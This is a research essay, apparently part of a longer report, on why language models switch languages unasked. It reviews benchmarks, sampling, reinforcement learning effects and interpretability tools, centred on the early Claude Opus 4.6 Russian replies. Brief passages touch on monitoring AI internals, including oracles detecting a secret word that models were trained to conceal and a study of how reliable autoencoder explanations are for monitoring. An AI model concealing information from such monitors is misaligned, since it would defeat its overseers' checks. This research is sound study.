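Most unrequested switches have ordinary causes. Training may have taught the model to favour another language, or the model may give words in two languages similar probabilities, so that which one it outputs is a matter of chance. Models switch more readily in reasoning text, probably because training for reasoning mostly rewards correct answers, whatever language the reasoning is in. Some evidence also suggests that reasoning text moves towards the language that the model's middle layers are closest to, although this does not explain the timing of a switch.

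### One state, two languages

Suppose a model has written half a solution in English, and its activations give a probability of 0.6 to the English token "next" and 0.4 to a Chinese token with the same meaning. The program draws one of them at random, using those probabilities. If we ran the same text a hundred times, the solution would continue in Chinese about forty times, but the activations before the draw would be identical in every run. They would differ only from the following step, when the chosen token is part of the input.

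A Chinese token in the text makes further Chinese more likely, so one sampled token can settle the language of a whole paragraph. A switch is also more likely to occur somewhere in a longer text. If the chance of a switch is 1 in 1,000 at each token, a 100-token answer has about a 10% chance of containing one, while 5,000 tokens of reasoning have a chance of over 99%.

The 0.4 probability of writing Chinese is still a fact about the model's state, but it was the same in the sixty runs that stayed in English. Claim (b) is false in this example because nothing in the activations changed at the switch until the Chinese token was in the text.

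The software that runs a model can alter the odds before the draw. It divides the vector of scores z by a number T, called the temperature:

p = softmax(z / T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities in the example stay at 0.6 and 0.4. At 0.5, the Chinese token's probability falls to about 0.31, and at 2 it rises to about 0.45. As the temperature approaches 0, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. They keep the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some total, such as 75%, and draw from this set, which is called the nucleus.

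### Measuring language confusion

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave the name "language confusion" to output in a language other than the one the user wants, and built the first benchmark for it. The wanted language is that of the prompt unless the user asks for another. Language confusion can affect a whole response, a line or a single word. The Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of its prompts, the user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same language. In another 4,500, the user asks in English for an answer in a different language.

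A program identifies the language of each line, and the researchers calculate two main scores. The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate covers only the responses that pass this first test, and gives the share without stray foreign words. (For languages such as Arabic the test looks for English words, and for languages in the Latin alphabet it looks for characters from other scripts.) A model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English could have a perfect word-level score, because its one Arabic answer contains no English. The researchers therefore also combine the two rates L and W into a harmonic mean:

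2·L·W / (L + W)

With rates of 1% and 100%, this is about 2%.

When users wrote in the language they wanted, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a line-level pass rate of 98.9%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had a rate of 46.0% and passed on none of the Korean prompts, while its successor, Llama 3.1, reached 99.0%. Models did worse when users asked in English for a response in another language, and the best reached 95.4%. Marchisio and colleagues found more language confusion on complex prompts than on simple ones, but no clear effect of length among the complex prompts.

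When a model never answers Korean in Korean, the cause seems to be instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to respond to requests. Chance cannot explain a failure that consistent. On six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, the untuned Llama 3 passed the line test 94.7% of the time and the tuned version 12.1%. The researchers tuned the base version of Cohere's Command R themselves. Tuning on English examples alone reduced its pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while tuning on a mixture with 10% multilingual data raised it to 98.3%.

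Random sampling accounts for many stray words but has much less effect on the language of whole lines. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, Command R's word-level pass rate in six languages that do not use the Latin alphabet fell from 97.2% to roughly 85% (the paper gives both 83.5% and 86.5%). Its line-level pass rate stayed between 96.8% and 98.9% at every setting they tried.

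The researchers also examined 15 Chinese responses from Command R, 1,500 tokens in all. At nine of these tokens, which they call confusion points, the model wrongly began to write English. At one confusion point, the English word "called" was only the third most likely token, but it had a probability of 0.221 within the nucleus, and the program drew it. This is a real case of what the example illustrated with a probability of 0.4. The nucleus held an average of 3.6 tokens at confusion points and 1.6 elsewhere, so the switches tended to occur where the model had several plausible continuations. Nine cases from one model are too few to establish how common this is.

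*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still uses the benchmark for tasks in which models write text. It does this instead of measuring how well skills transfer between languages, because an answer in the wrong language leaves no valid output to assess.

### When the wrong word is the likeliest

Later models make fewer such errors but still make some. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, and counted the responses containing any character from an unintended script.

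| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese | Stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

At confusion points in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the token in the wrong language was the most probable one 56.74% of the time. Greedy decoding would also have chosen it in those cases, so unlucky sampling can explain fewer than half of the switches. A token in the right language was among the three most probable 99.29% of the time.

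One reason why the wrong token can come first lies in the unembedding matrix. A token's score is the product of three numbers:

score = (length of the activation) × (length of the token's row) × (cosine between them)

Suppose that the activation has a length of 20. A Korean token has a row of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the activation, and a Chinese token has a row of length 1.3 and a cosine of 0.4. The activation points more towards the Korean token, but the Korean token scores 10 and the Chinese token scores 10.4. If these were the only two tokens, the Chinese one would have a probability of 60%. In this case the model writes Chinese because the Chinese token has a longer row, which is a fixed property of the model's vocabulary.

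The rows in real models differ in this way. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have rows among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from languages with little training text. At one confusion point, when Zhang and colleagues divided each score by the length of its row, the wrong tokens disappeared from the top ten. They note that row length cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many long rows. Row length therefore doesn't help with the counting problem.

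They also trained a small network to predict from the final activation which groups of scripts may come next, and used its predictions to block the other scripts, with some exceptions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced stray Chinese and Japanese from 1.0% of responses to none and stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%. The final activation therefore usually still contains enough information to identify the right script when the model is about to write the wrong one, so a stray word usually doesn't mean that the model has lost the information about which language to use.

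### Changing one token, or a hundred neurons

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested how much a language switch depends on the first wrong token. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which often responds in English to prompts in other languages, and a version of the same model tuned on many languages. Whenever the first model switched, they replaced the token where the switch began (the "confusion point") with the one the multilingual version would have produced, then let the first model continue.

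This change to the text, made without directly altering the activations, raised the average line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%, and the rate for Chinese from 19.3% to 57.3%. In many cases the model then kept to the right language by itself. We would expect this if the first English word causes much of the English that follows. It also counts against the idea that the model had already entered a lasting English mode before writing that word. In the remaining cases the tendency towards English was strong enough to return.

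The researchers then used the tuned lens to read the layers just before the first wrong token, and compared the readings with those from correct responses. In the early and middle layers, English words dominated in both groups. In the last few layers, words in the right language overtook English in the correct responses but not in the others. The difference at the very end is almost guaranteed, because the researchers sorted the responses by the language the model wrote. The middle layers are more informative, and they looked much the same whether or not the model was about to switch.

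An intervention by Nie and colleagues supports this. They looked for neurons that mattered at confusion points in the original model but much less in the multilingual one. Switching off 100 of them raised the average share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78% across 14 languages, though Korean reached only 40%. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Most neurons that mattered at confusion points were in the last layers, which is consistent with the success of retraining only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B.

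The text of the prompt can also cause a switch. When Tamo and colleagues added wrong answers in English to general knowledge questions, the share of Qwen-3-32B's responses in the intended language fell from 45% to 24%. If Cursor was right to blame its agent's use of Chinese on a problem with the chat context, that is another example.

### Training that rewards only the answer

Reasoning models drew public attention to the problem again in 2025, first with o1 and then with DeepSeek-R1, whose developers described language mixing during training. According to *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, and accuracy fell somewhat. Some observers took this as a sign that mixing helps a model reason.

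The same study measured language mixing at different stages of training in two families of models. The researchers gave each model 500 mathematics problems in English and Chinese and counted the responses that switched between the two languages, ignoring formulas and standard mathematical terms. The last training stage in the table is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check.

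| Model | Latest kind of training | Mixed responses to Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction only | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9% |
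| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards for correct answers, plus the language reward | 27.1% |

These switches occurred under greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause them. At each switch, QwQ-32B-Preview must have given the foreign-language token the highest probability. Its responses to Chinese prompts switched language 7.2 times on average, but only 4% of their tokens were in English. Many switches were for a technical term, such as "Pythagorean identity", or a stock phrase, such as "wait a minute". Sometimes the model changed language completely when it was stuck, and it often still failed to solve the problem.

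QwQ-32B-Preview rarely switched in the opposite direction. With English prompts, it mixed in Chinese in only 0.6% of cases, about three problems out of 500. Switches from English to another language, such as the o1 examples or Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, are therefore unusual even among unrequested switches.

The comparison between training stages gives some evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, but the models differ in more than one way, and the researchers call their claim preliminary. DeepSeek-R1 also mixed languages more than R1-Zero, although only R1 was trained with a reward against mixing. This contradicts DeepSeek's account, and the researchers suggest that greedy decoding may explain the discrepancy.

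They then followed one small model through reinforcement learning on English problems. The training method generates several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. At the start, 25% of the answers were mixed. These scored 0.438 on average and the others 0.281, so the overall average was:

0.25 × 0.438 + 0.75 × 0.281 ≈ 0.320

Mixed answers were 0.118 above it and the others 0.039 below, so training made mixing more common. After 1,800 steps every answer was mixed.

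Language mixing need not be useful in itself to spread, because the method reinforces everything in a successful answer, including habits that merely accompany success. At step 1,200, answers in one language scored higher than mixed ones (0.611 against 0.555), yet mixing continued to spread. The figures are hard to reconcile with the main test, in which two larger models of the same series never mixed languages on English prompts.

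### Does mixing help?

To test whether mixing improves reasoning, the researchers blocked all English tokens when QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. But blocking English improved accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance examination. The researchers think the model tends to switch to English, which usually helps but hurts on material it handles better in Chinese. They also say that blocking tokens may itself reduce performance. A model that has learned to write "wait a minute" before checking its work might check less often if it cannot write those words.

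They then compared complete answers with and without a switch at a single position, including some positions where they forced one. They labelled 2,670 positions for the examination questions. The switch did not affect whether the final answer was correct in 76% of cases, turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14%, and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10%. A small network trained on such labels then used the model's activations to block or force switches while the model wrote. It improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 on the examination questions, though results varied widely between repetitions.

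The study's conclusion that mixing is a "deliberate strategy" goes beyond the evidence. Changing any word in a long solution can change the answer, so some of the 14% and the 10% may have nothing to do with language. A useful control would be to replace words with synonyms in the same language and count how often the answer changes. The improvement from the small network suggests that some switches help and that the activations partly indicate which ones, but it doesn't show that the model makes those switches because they help.

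### Do the hidden layers switch too?

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) looked for a connection between the reasoning text and the model's activations. They tested DeepSeek-R1, several smaller models trained on its output, and models from Alibaba and Google. They gave the models logic puzzles in six languages about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, with two to eight islanders to vary the difficulty. They also used 18 subjects from a multiple-choice test in 15 languages.

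Researchers identified the language of every line and computed the entropy of the languages' shares, which is higher when the text is more mixed. Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese prompts led to the most mixing, usually with English or Chinese, but the final answers mostly stayed in the user's language. Mixing increased with difficulty. In the 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, average entropy rose from 0.11 for elementary mathematics to 0.39 for college mathematics. Entropy was also higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects of similar difficulty.

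The study opens with a counting problem that switches from English to Chinese, but this example is not typical of its results. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 and the three models derived from it had an entropy of only 0.00 to 0.02 with English prompts. With Arabic prompts, the derived 70-billion-parameter model had an entropy of 0.51, compared with 0.08 for the Llama model it was made from. The derived model learned to reason by imitating R1's text, so it could have picked up the habit of switching languages without being trained with rewards itself.

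Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the script of the top-ranked token. For Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the hidden layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the last layers. On harder puzzles, the share of Latin script rose in both the layers and the reasoning text. Across difficulty levels, the correlation between these two shares ranged from 0.72 to 0.996 for Arabic and Hindi in three models. Forcing the models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles. The researchers conclude that language mixing reflects the language in which the model tends to process the problem.

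The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. They cover only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that rise with difficulty will be correlated across those levels. The reasoning text may also cause the lens readings, since activations computed on English text should look more English. The logit lens may also be biased towards English whatever the text. The result covers only Arabic and Hindi prompts, so it doesn't explain why a model would switch from English to Chinese.

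### Abrupt switches on harder problems

In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested eight models on mathematics problems in eight languages and at four difficulty levels. They told the models to reason and answer in each problem's language. Some models complied at every level and others never did. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reasoned in Arabic on 0% of Arabic problems, although it wrote at least 90% of its final answers in the right language, even on the hardest problems.

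Sometimes the change was sudden. The table shows a sudden change between the easiest level and the next in a 7-billion-parameter model, one of the smaller models trained on R1's output.

| Language of the problem | Reasoning in that language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |

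The model did better on the harder problems, and Shafique and Marchisio suggest that this is because it switched to a language it handles better. But the levels may also contain different kinds of problems. School problems are often short stories that a model has to understand in Swahili before calculating, while university problems tend to rely more on formulas. This difference could explain both the better scores and the switch, because formulas leave the model less Swahili to understand and to continue from.

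They also tested versions of two models whose weights had been rounded to save memory. The average share of reasoning in the requested language changed by −6.8 to +4.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the rounding method, with no consistent relation to accuracy. Rounding can therefore make switches more or less frequent, even though it has nothing to do with language.

### By-product or preferred language?

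If language mixing is a by-product of rewarding only correct answers, it should grow during that training and shrink when trainers also reward language consistency. It should be rarer in final answers, which users read and trainers check, than in the reasoning before them. Mixing need not improve the answers, and the middle layers need not change before a switch. Most of the evidence fits this explanation, except for the unexpected order of R1-Zero and R1.

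If the text instead follows the language in which the model represents the problem, the model should switch to the language closest to its middle-layer representations, and models trained on different mixtures of languages should switch to different languages. This explains why Hindi and Arabic reasoning so often turns into English. It fits the counting problem only if that model's middle layers were closer to Chinese, which nobody has checked.

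The two explanations are compatible. Rewarding only the answer may remove the pressure to stay in the user's language, while the model's representations determine which language it switches to. But if a change in those representations triggers the switch, the middle layers should begin to favour the new language just before it, and Wang and colleagues' averages cannot show this timing. Nie and colleagues provide the closest evidence, from a Llama model that does not write reasoning text. Its middle layers favoured English whether or not it was about to switch, but its last layers varied in whether they moved away from English in time.

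## What was found inside a Claude model that answered English in Russian?

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Researchers who read the activations found that the model seemed to have inferred the user's native language well before it began to reply, so the switch reflected an internal state that was already in place. The evidence comes from only five transcripts, and nobody has reported altering the inferred language to see whether the reply changes with it.

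### A message written in English

Anthropic gives one of the prompts in the system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model. The prompt is a message from someone in serious distress, and it opens "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka". The whole message is in English, but an early version of the model replied in Russian.

The obvious explanation is that the word "vodka" led the model to treat the user as Russian. The researchers could check this because a word cannot affect the activations at the words before it. If the activations already represent Russian before "vodka", the thirteenth word, then "vodka" can't be the reason.

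### Turning activations into text

The simplest of the three instruments was a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. When active, this feature directly raises the scores of words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", so the researchers took it to represent Russia.

They also used an activation oracle, a language model that receives an activation as part of its input and describes it in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models to answer questions. The oracle's prompt contains a question and one or more placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation v from the model under study, rescale it to the length of the oracle's own activation h, and add it:

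h (new) = h + (length of h) · v / (length of v)

If v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h has length 10, Karvonen and colleagues double v and add (6, 8). They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about a model's instructions. They tested an oracle on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model.

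For each activation, Anthropic's oracle for Opus 4.6 generated 256 tokens of free text about whatever the activation seemed to contain, rather than answering questions about it. The system card left the details of the oracle's training to later work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described the same investigation with a third instrument, the natural language autoencoder. Its explanations look much like the oracle's, and it may be the same tool under a new name. The two documents are therefore best read as accounts of one investigation, not as independent confirmation of each other.

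A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short explanation in English. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Researchers measure its success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

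Each error is a squared distance, averaged over many activations. Suppose one activation is (3, 1, 2), the average is (1, 1, 0) and the reconstruction is (2, 1, 1). The reconstruction's error is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the average's error is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so the FVE for this activation is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Anthropic's autoencoders reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

In the first stage of training, another Claude model reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer and the reconstructor train on these guesses, paired with the corresponding activations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to better reconstructions. This reward doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the first stage in early experiments,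 some runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose.

### "Russian" before "vodka"

At "next", the sixth word of the message, the oracle's description included "the text opens with Russian". The Russia feature became active at the same word. At "sitting", three words before "vodka", the oracle described "a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. So "vodka" was not the first source of the Russian representation and was not necessary for the Russian reply, though it may have strengthened both. They do not report how often they ran the altered prompt or which other words they could change before the reply returned to English.

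To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers took one transcript for each of the five languages, generated explanations throughout it, and searched them for language names. In all five transcripts, the language of the later reply appeared persistently in the explanations, well before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the language names weren't random.

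The published curves are averaged over windows of 5% of a transcript, so some mentions that came after a switch could appear slightly before it. This does not affect the readings at "next" and "sitting", because each was taken at a single token.

### Translated prompts, untranslated replies

The researchers suspected that some of the training data was faulty, because the representations were so persistent and often came before any plausible cue. If someone translates a Russian prompt into English but leaves its Russian reply as it is, a model trained on that example learns to write Russian after English text.

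However, nearly all other English prompts have English replies, so the model can predict the Russian reply only if it picks up signs that the prompt was originally Russian, such as slightly unusual phrasing or a typical topic. Training on such pairs would teach the model to detect the original language and reply in it. This would explain why Russian appeared in the activations so early and how one kind of fault could produce replies in five languages.

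The researchers later found training data that matched this description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that this data caused the switches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that the data corroborated their hypothesis, which is more accurate. Neither account reports how many faulty examples there were or whether a model trained without them stopped switching.

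Even so, this is probably the strongest part of the case, because the researchers predicted a specific and rather odd fault in the data and then found it. That discovery does not depend on any single explanation being accurate. It also means this switch had a different cause from the language mixing that seems to come from rewarding only correct answers.

### What changed, and when

Claim (b) is about a change at the moment the output language switches. In the Russian case, someone who saw the reply could have correctly concluded that the model's activations represented Russian. They would probably have been wrong to conclude that this began when the model started writing Russian, because the readings show Russian from the sixth word of the prompt.

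The readings do not rule out a further change at the start of the reply. A search for the word "Russian" cannot distinguish inferring that the user's first language is Russian from expecting to answer in Russian. The instruments also read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, but in experiments on other models, the last layers did much to determine the output language. The model may have represented the user's language throughout the prompt and used it to choose an output language only when the reply began.

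The switch also does not show that the model acquired a new disposition during the conversation, since its weights did not change. If the explanation from the training data is right, then before the user wrote anything, the model already had a habit of answering apparently translated prompts in their original language. This habit is a disposition in a narrow sense, but it concerns only the choice of language. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the model had different values or solved problems differently when it wrote in Russian.

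### How reliable are the explanations?

Taken literally, the oracle's claim at "next" is false, because the text opens in English. Natural language autoencoders often make such mistakes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran theirs on a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims were right 64% of the time about a text's theme, 28% about people or other entities, and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. The claim about Russian is broad and kept recurring, so it meets both criteria.

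A good reconstruction score does not make an explanation more believable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder, built for a small Qwen model, that was trained in its first stage on deliberately false guesses about the text. It reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an autoencoder trained normally. Yet only 0.7% of its claims were true, and the normal autoencoder managed only 7.6%.

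Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap by turning explanations back into activations and checking which came closest to the original. The right explanation came closer than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than a version of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is within about one and a half standard errors of chance. The test used one autoencoder and claims about the text of a conversation. Claims about what a model infers are harder to check and may be even less reliable.

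Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that a short final training stage that rewards true claims reduced false ones, but that using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague.

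The explanations named the language of the later reply in all five transcripts, which random invention cannot easily explain. A more serious possibility is that the verbalizer made the inference itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem for oracles, which may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. Here, the verbalizer might have recovered the words "Mom is sleeping in the next" and added the Russian background on its own.

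This worry is realistic because the verbalizer is a modified copy of the model under study. Anthropic usually starts its autoencoders from versions of Claude already trained on examples of prompts and replies, and the faulty data consisted of such examples. The verbalizer may therefore have learned the same association between certain English phrases and Russian. If so, its explanations would still show what such a model tends to infer from the text, but not that the original model had inferred it by the sixth word.

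Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer is less able to make such inferences because it sees only one activation, not the whole text. They also point out that nobody asked it about Russian, whereas an oracle asked a direct question can guess a plausible answer. The best evidence against this worry is the sparse autoencoder feature, which also indicated Russia from "next" onward. The feature is a simple calculation on the activation, with far less capacity to add an inference of its own. But the system card reports this check for only one of the five transcripts.

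The feature also supports a weaker claim than the explanations do, because it indicates that the activation represents Russia but not that the model believes anything about the user. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation can identify an activation correctly and still be wrong about its role in the model, because the reconstruction score tests only whether the activation can be reconstructed from the explanation. In this case, "the user is a Russian speaker" and "this text resembles translations from Russian" might produce nearly the same reconstruction, and the faulty training data would have required only the second. The readings therefore cannot establish Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' claim that the model becomes "fixated" on the user's language.

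### Would the same reading appear without a switch?

The researchers chose the five transcripts because the model had switched language in them. They do not report how often the same versions of Opus 4.6 represented a user's native language and then replied in English, so we can't tell whether the representation is more common in conversations with a switch than in ordinary ones.

It may be quite common for language models to represent a writer's native language internally. Bazzani and Mossing collected 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages, including Chinese, Korean and Arabic but not Russian, and removed those that revealed the writer's native language. They then asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to identify each writer's native language. They gave it either the essay or an autoencoder's explanations of Qwen's own activations at a few random points in the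 essay. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations.

This suggests that the activations contained information about the writer's background that was hard to elicit by asking the model. Some of the inference may have come from the verbalizer here too, and Qwen3 is a much smaller model than Opus 4.6. But these were ordinary essays, with no faulty training data or switch of language to explain the result. Representing a writer's native language would help a model predict text, since that language affects which words are likely to come next.

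If most models make this inference, the early versions of Opus 4.6 were unusual only in switching languages because of it. Another model might represent the distressed user as a Russian speaker and still answer in English, so its text would not reveal the inference. Researchers could check this by comparing the five transcripts with similar messages that received English replies. If Russian were just as prominent inside the model in both groups, the cause of the switch would have to lie in a later step.

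### The missing intervention

Researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, but neither document reports a test in which they edited the activations directly to change the represented language and then observed the reply. We therefore don't know whether that representation caused the Russian reply or merely accompanied it.

Reading more explanations would not settle this. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

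Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did make such interventions in other cases. In the rhyme about the carrot, the explanation at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the explanation so that it described a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other:

d = reconstruction (edited) − reconstruction (original)

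They then rescaled d and added it to the model's activation at that point. When the steering was strong enough, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although this worked only about half the time. In another case, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers, as the user had asked. This is better evidence that the representation matters, because neither word is a number that the steering could simply have pushed the model to write.

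Researchers could test the Russian case with the same method. They could change "Russian" to "Korean" in the explanations of the user's message, add the resulting vector to the activations before the reply, and see which language the model uses. A Korean reply would be strong evidence that the model's guess about the user's native language controlled the output language. To check that the vector does not just make Korean words more likely, they could also add it to a version of the model trained without the faulty data, on prompts it normally answers in English.

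The result is hard to predict from earlier experiments. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the word for "hello" but not the language of a continued passage. Choosing a reply language to suit the user seems closer to the "hello" task, so the swap might well work. If the reply stayed Russian, the inference could still be the cause, because the model may carry the same information at other tokens or layers. In the rhyme experiment, replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote, even though steering in the same direction often did.

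## When answers differ between languages, has the model's state changed?

The language in use can change what a model says as well as how it says it. The same model may name the right capital of Canada in English and the wrong one in Chinese, solve fewer problems when it has to reason in the user's language, and reply more warmly in Hindi than in Russian. These results are the strongest evidence for the view that a change of language goes with a change inside the model. But a model can give different answers while its middle layers represent the same content. Few studies have examined where inside a model its answers diverge, and most of those concern facts.

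### Three places where a difference can arise

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Canada, and it answers Ottawa in English and Toronto in Chinese. The middle layers may represent Ottawa after the English question and Toronto after the Chinese one. Or they may represent Ottawa both times, and the model fails when converting this content into Chinese words. The model may also have learned different associations from each language's texts. For example, if Chinese texts mention Toronto much more often than Ottawa, answering in Chinese could itself make Toronto more likely.

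Such an association may change the content or only the choice of words. Suppose the content gives Ottawa a score of 5 and Toronto a score of 4 in both languages, but an association with Chinese text adds 2 to Toronto's score near the output. Toronto's score in Chinese is then 6, higher than Ottawa's 5. If these were the only two answers, softmax would give Ottawa 73% in English and Toronto 73% in Chinese, even though the content was the same in both runs.

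The popular view fits better when the represented language influences the answer, as when representing Chinese makes the model more likely to name one city than another. It fits less well when the last layers just fail to produce a Chinese name, because the model has not reached a different conclusion in Chinese.

### Ottawa and Toronto

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind by collecting 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. Every question ends with words that mean "The answer is:", so the model's next words are its answer. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 in 12 of the languages. They also tested BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model trained on a more balanced mix of languages, in seven. Llama-2 answered 81% of the questions correctly in English and 54% in Chinese.

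The researchers used the logit lens to track the correct answer through the layers, in the language of the question and in English. When Llama-2 answered correctly, both words began to rise in the ranking at around layer 12. From layer 28, the English word fell while the word in the question's language kept rising. In BLOOM, the same stages began at layers 15 and 19.

They then examined questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. The correct answer still rose in the ranking in the middle layers, but a wrong word in the question's language ranked above it by the last layers. When they asked Llama-2 for the capital of Canada in Chinese, the lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多 (Toronto).

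The lens is biased towards English in Llama-2, so Wang and colleagues also compared activations directly. Activations for questions about different relations, such as a capital and an official language, became less similar from around layer 9, and those for questions about different capitals from layer 12. Activations for the same question in two languages stayed similar until layer 28. This contrast is more informative than the similarity score, which peaked at about 0.8, because even unrelated activations often have high cosine similarity. The contrast suggests that the middle layers distinguish between facts in much the same way whatever the language.

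To test whether the last layers cause the errors, the researchers replaced them with a simple formula that estimates the final activation from an earlier one, h:

f(h) = β·W h + b

The matrix W is an average Jacobian, the same kind of table the Jacobian lens uses. They calculated it separately for each language, using 25 questions per relation that the model had answered correctly. W tends to underestimate changes, and the number β corrects for this. In Llama-2 the formula starts from layer 30, so it bypasses only the last two of 32 layers.

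| Model and language | Correct answers, original model | Correct answers with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, average of 12 languages | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Llama-2, English | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-2, Chinese | 53.9% | 61.4% |
| BLOOM, average of 7 languages | 43.2% | 51.7% |
| BLOOM, English | 46.8% | 58.2% |

The improvement shows that the activation sometimes contains enough information for the right answer when the model's own last layers produce a wrong one. But the formula also helped in English, and in BLOOM it helped English more than the average language, so some of the errors it corrects must have a cause other than converting an answer from English. Most of the difference between languages also remained. Llama-2's deficit in Chinese compared with English shrank only from 27.5 to 23.7 percentage points. The formula may be too crude to do the conversion properly, or much of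 the difference may arise before layer 30.

### Failing to retrieve a fact

Other work suggests that some errors arise earlier. Lu and Eickhoff (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, describe a mechanism for recalling facts that works best in English. On their account, models also use it for questions in other languages and then translate the answer back. Like Wang and colleagues, they found that a model may translate the answer wrongly, but they also found that a question in another language may not engage the mechanism strongly enough. In the second case the content differs, because the model never retrieves a fact it could have retrieved in English.

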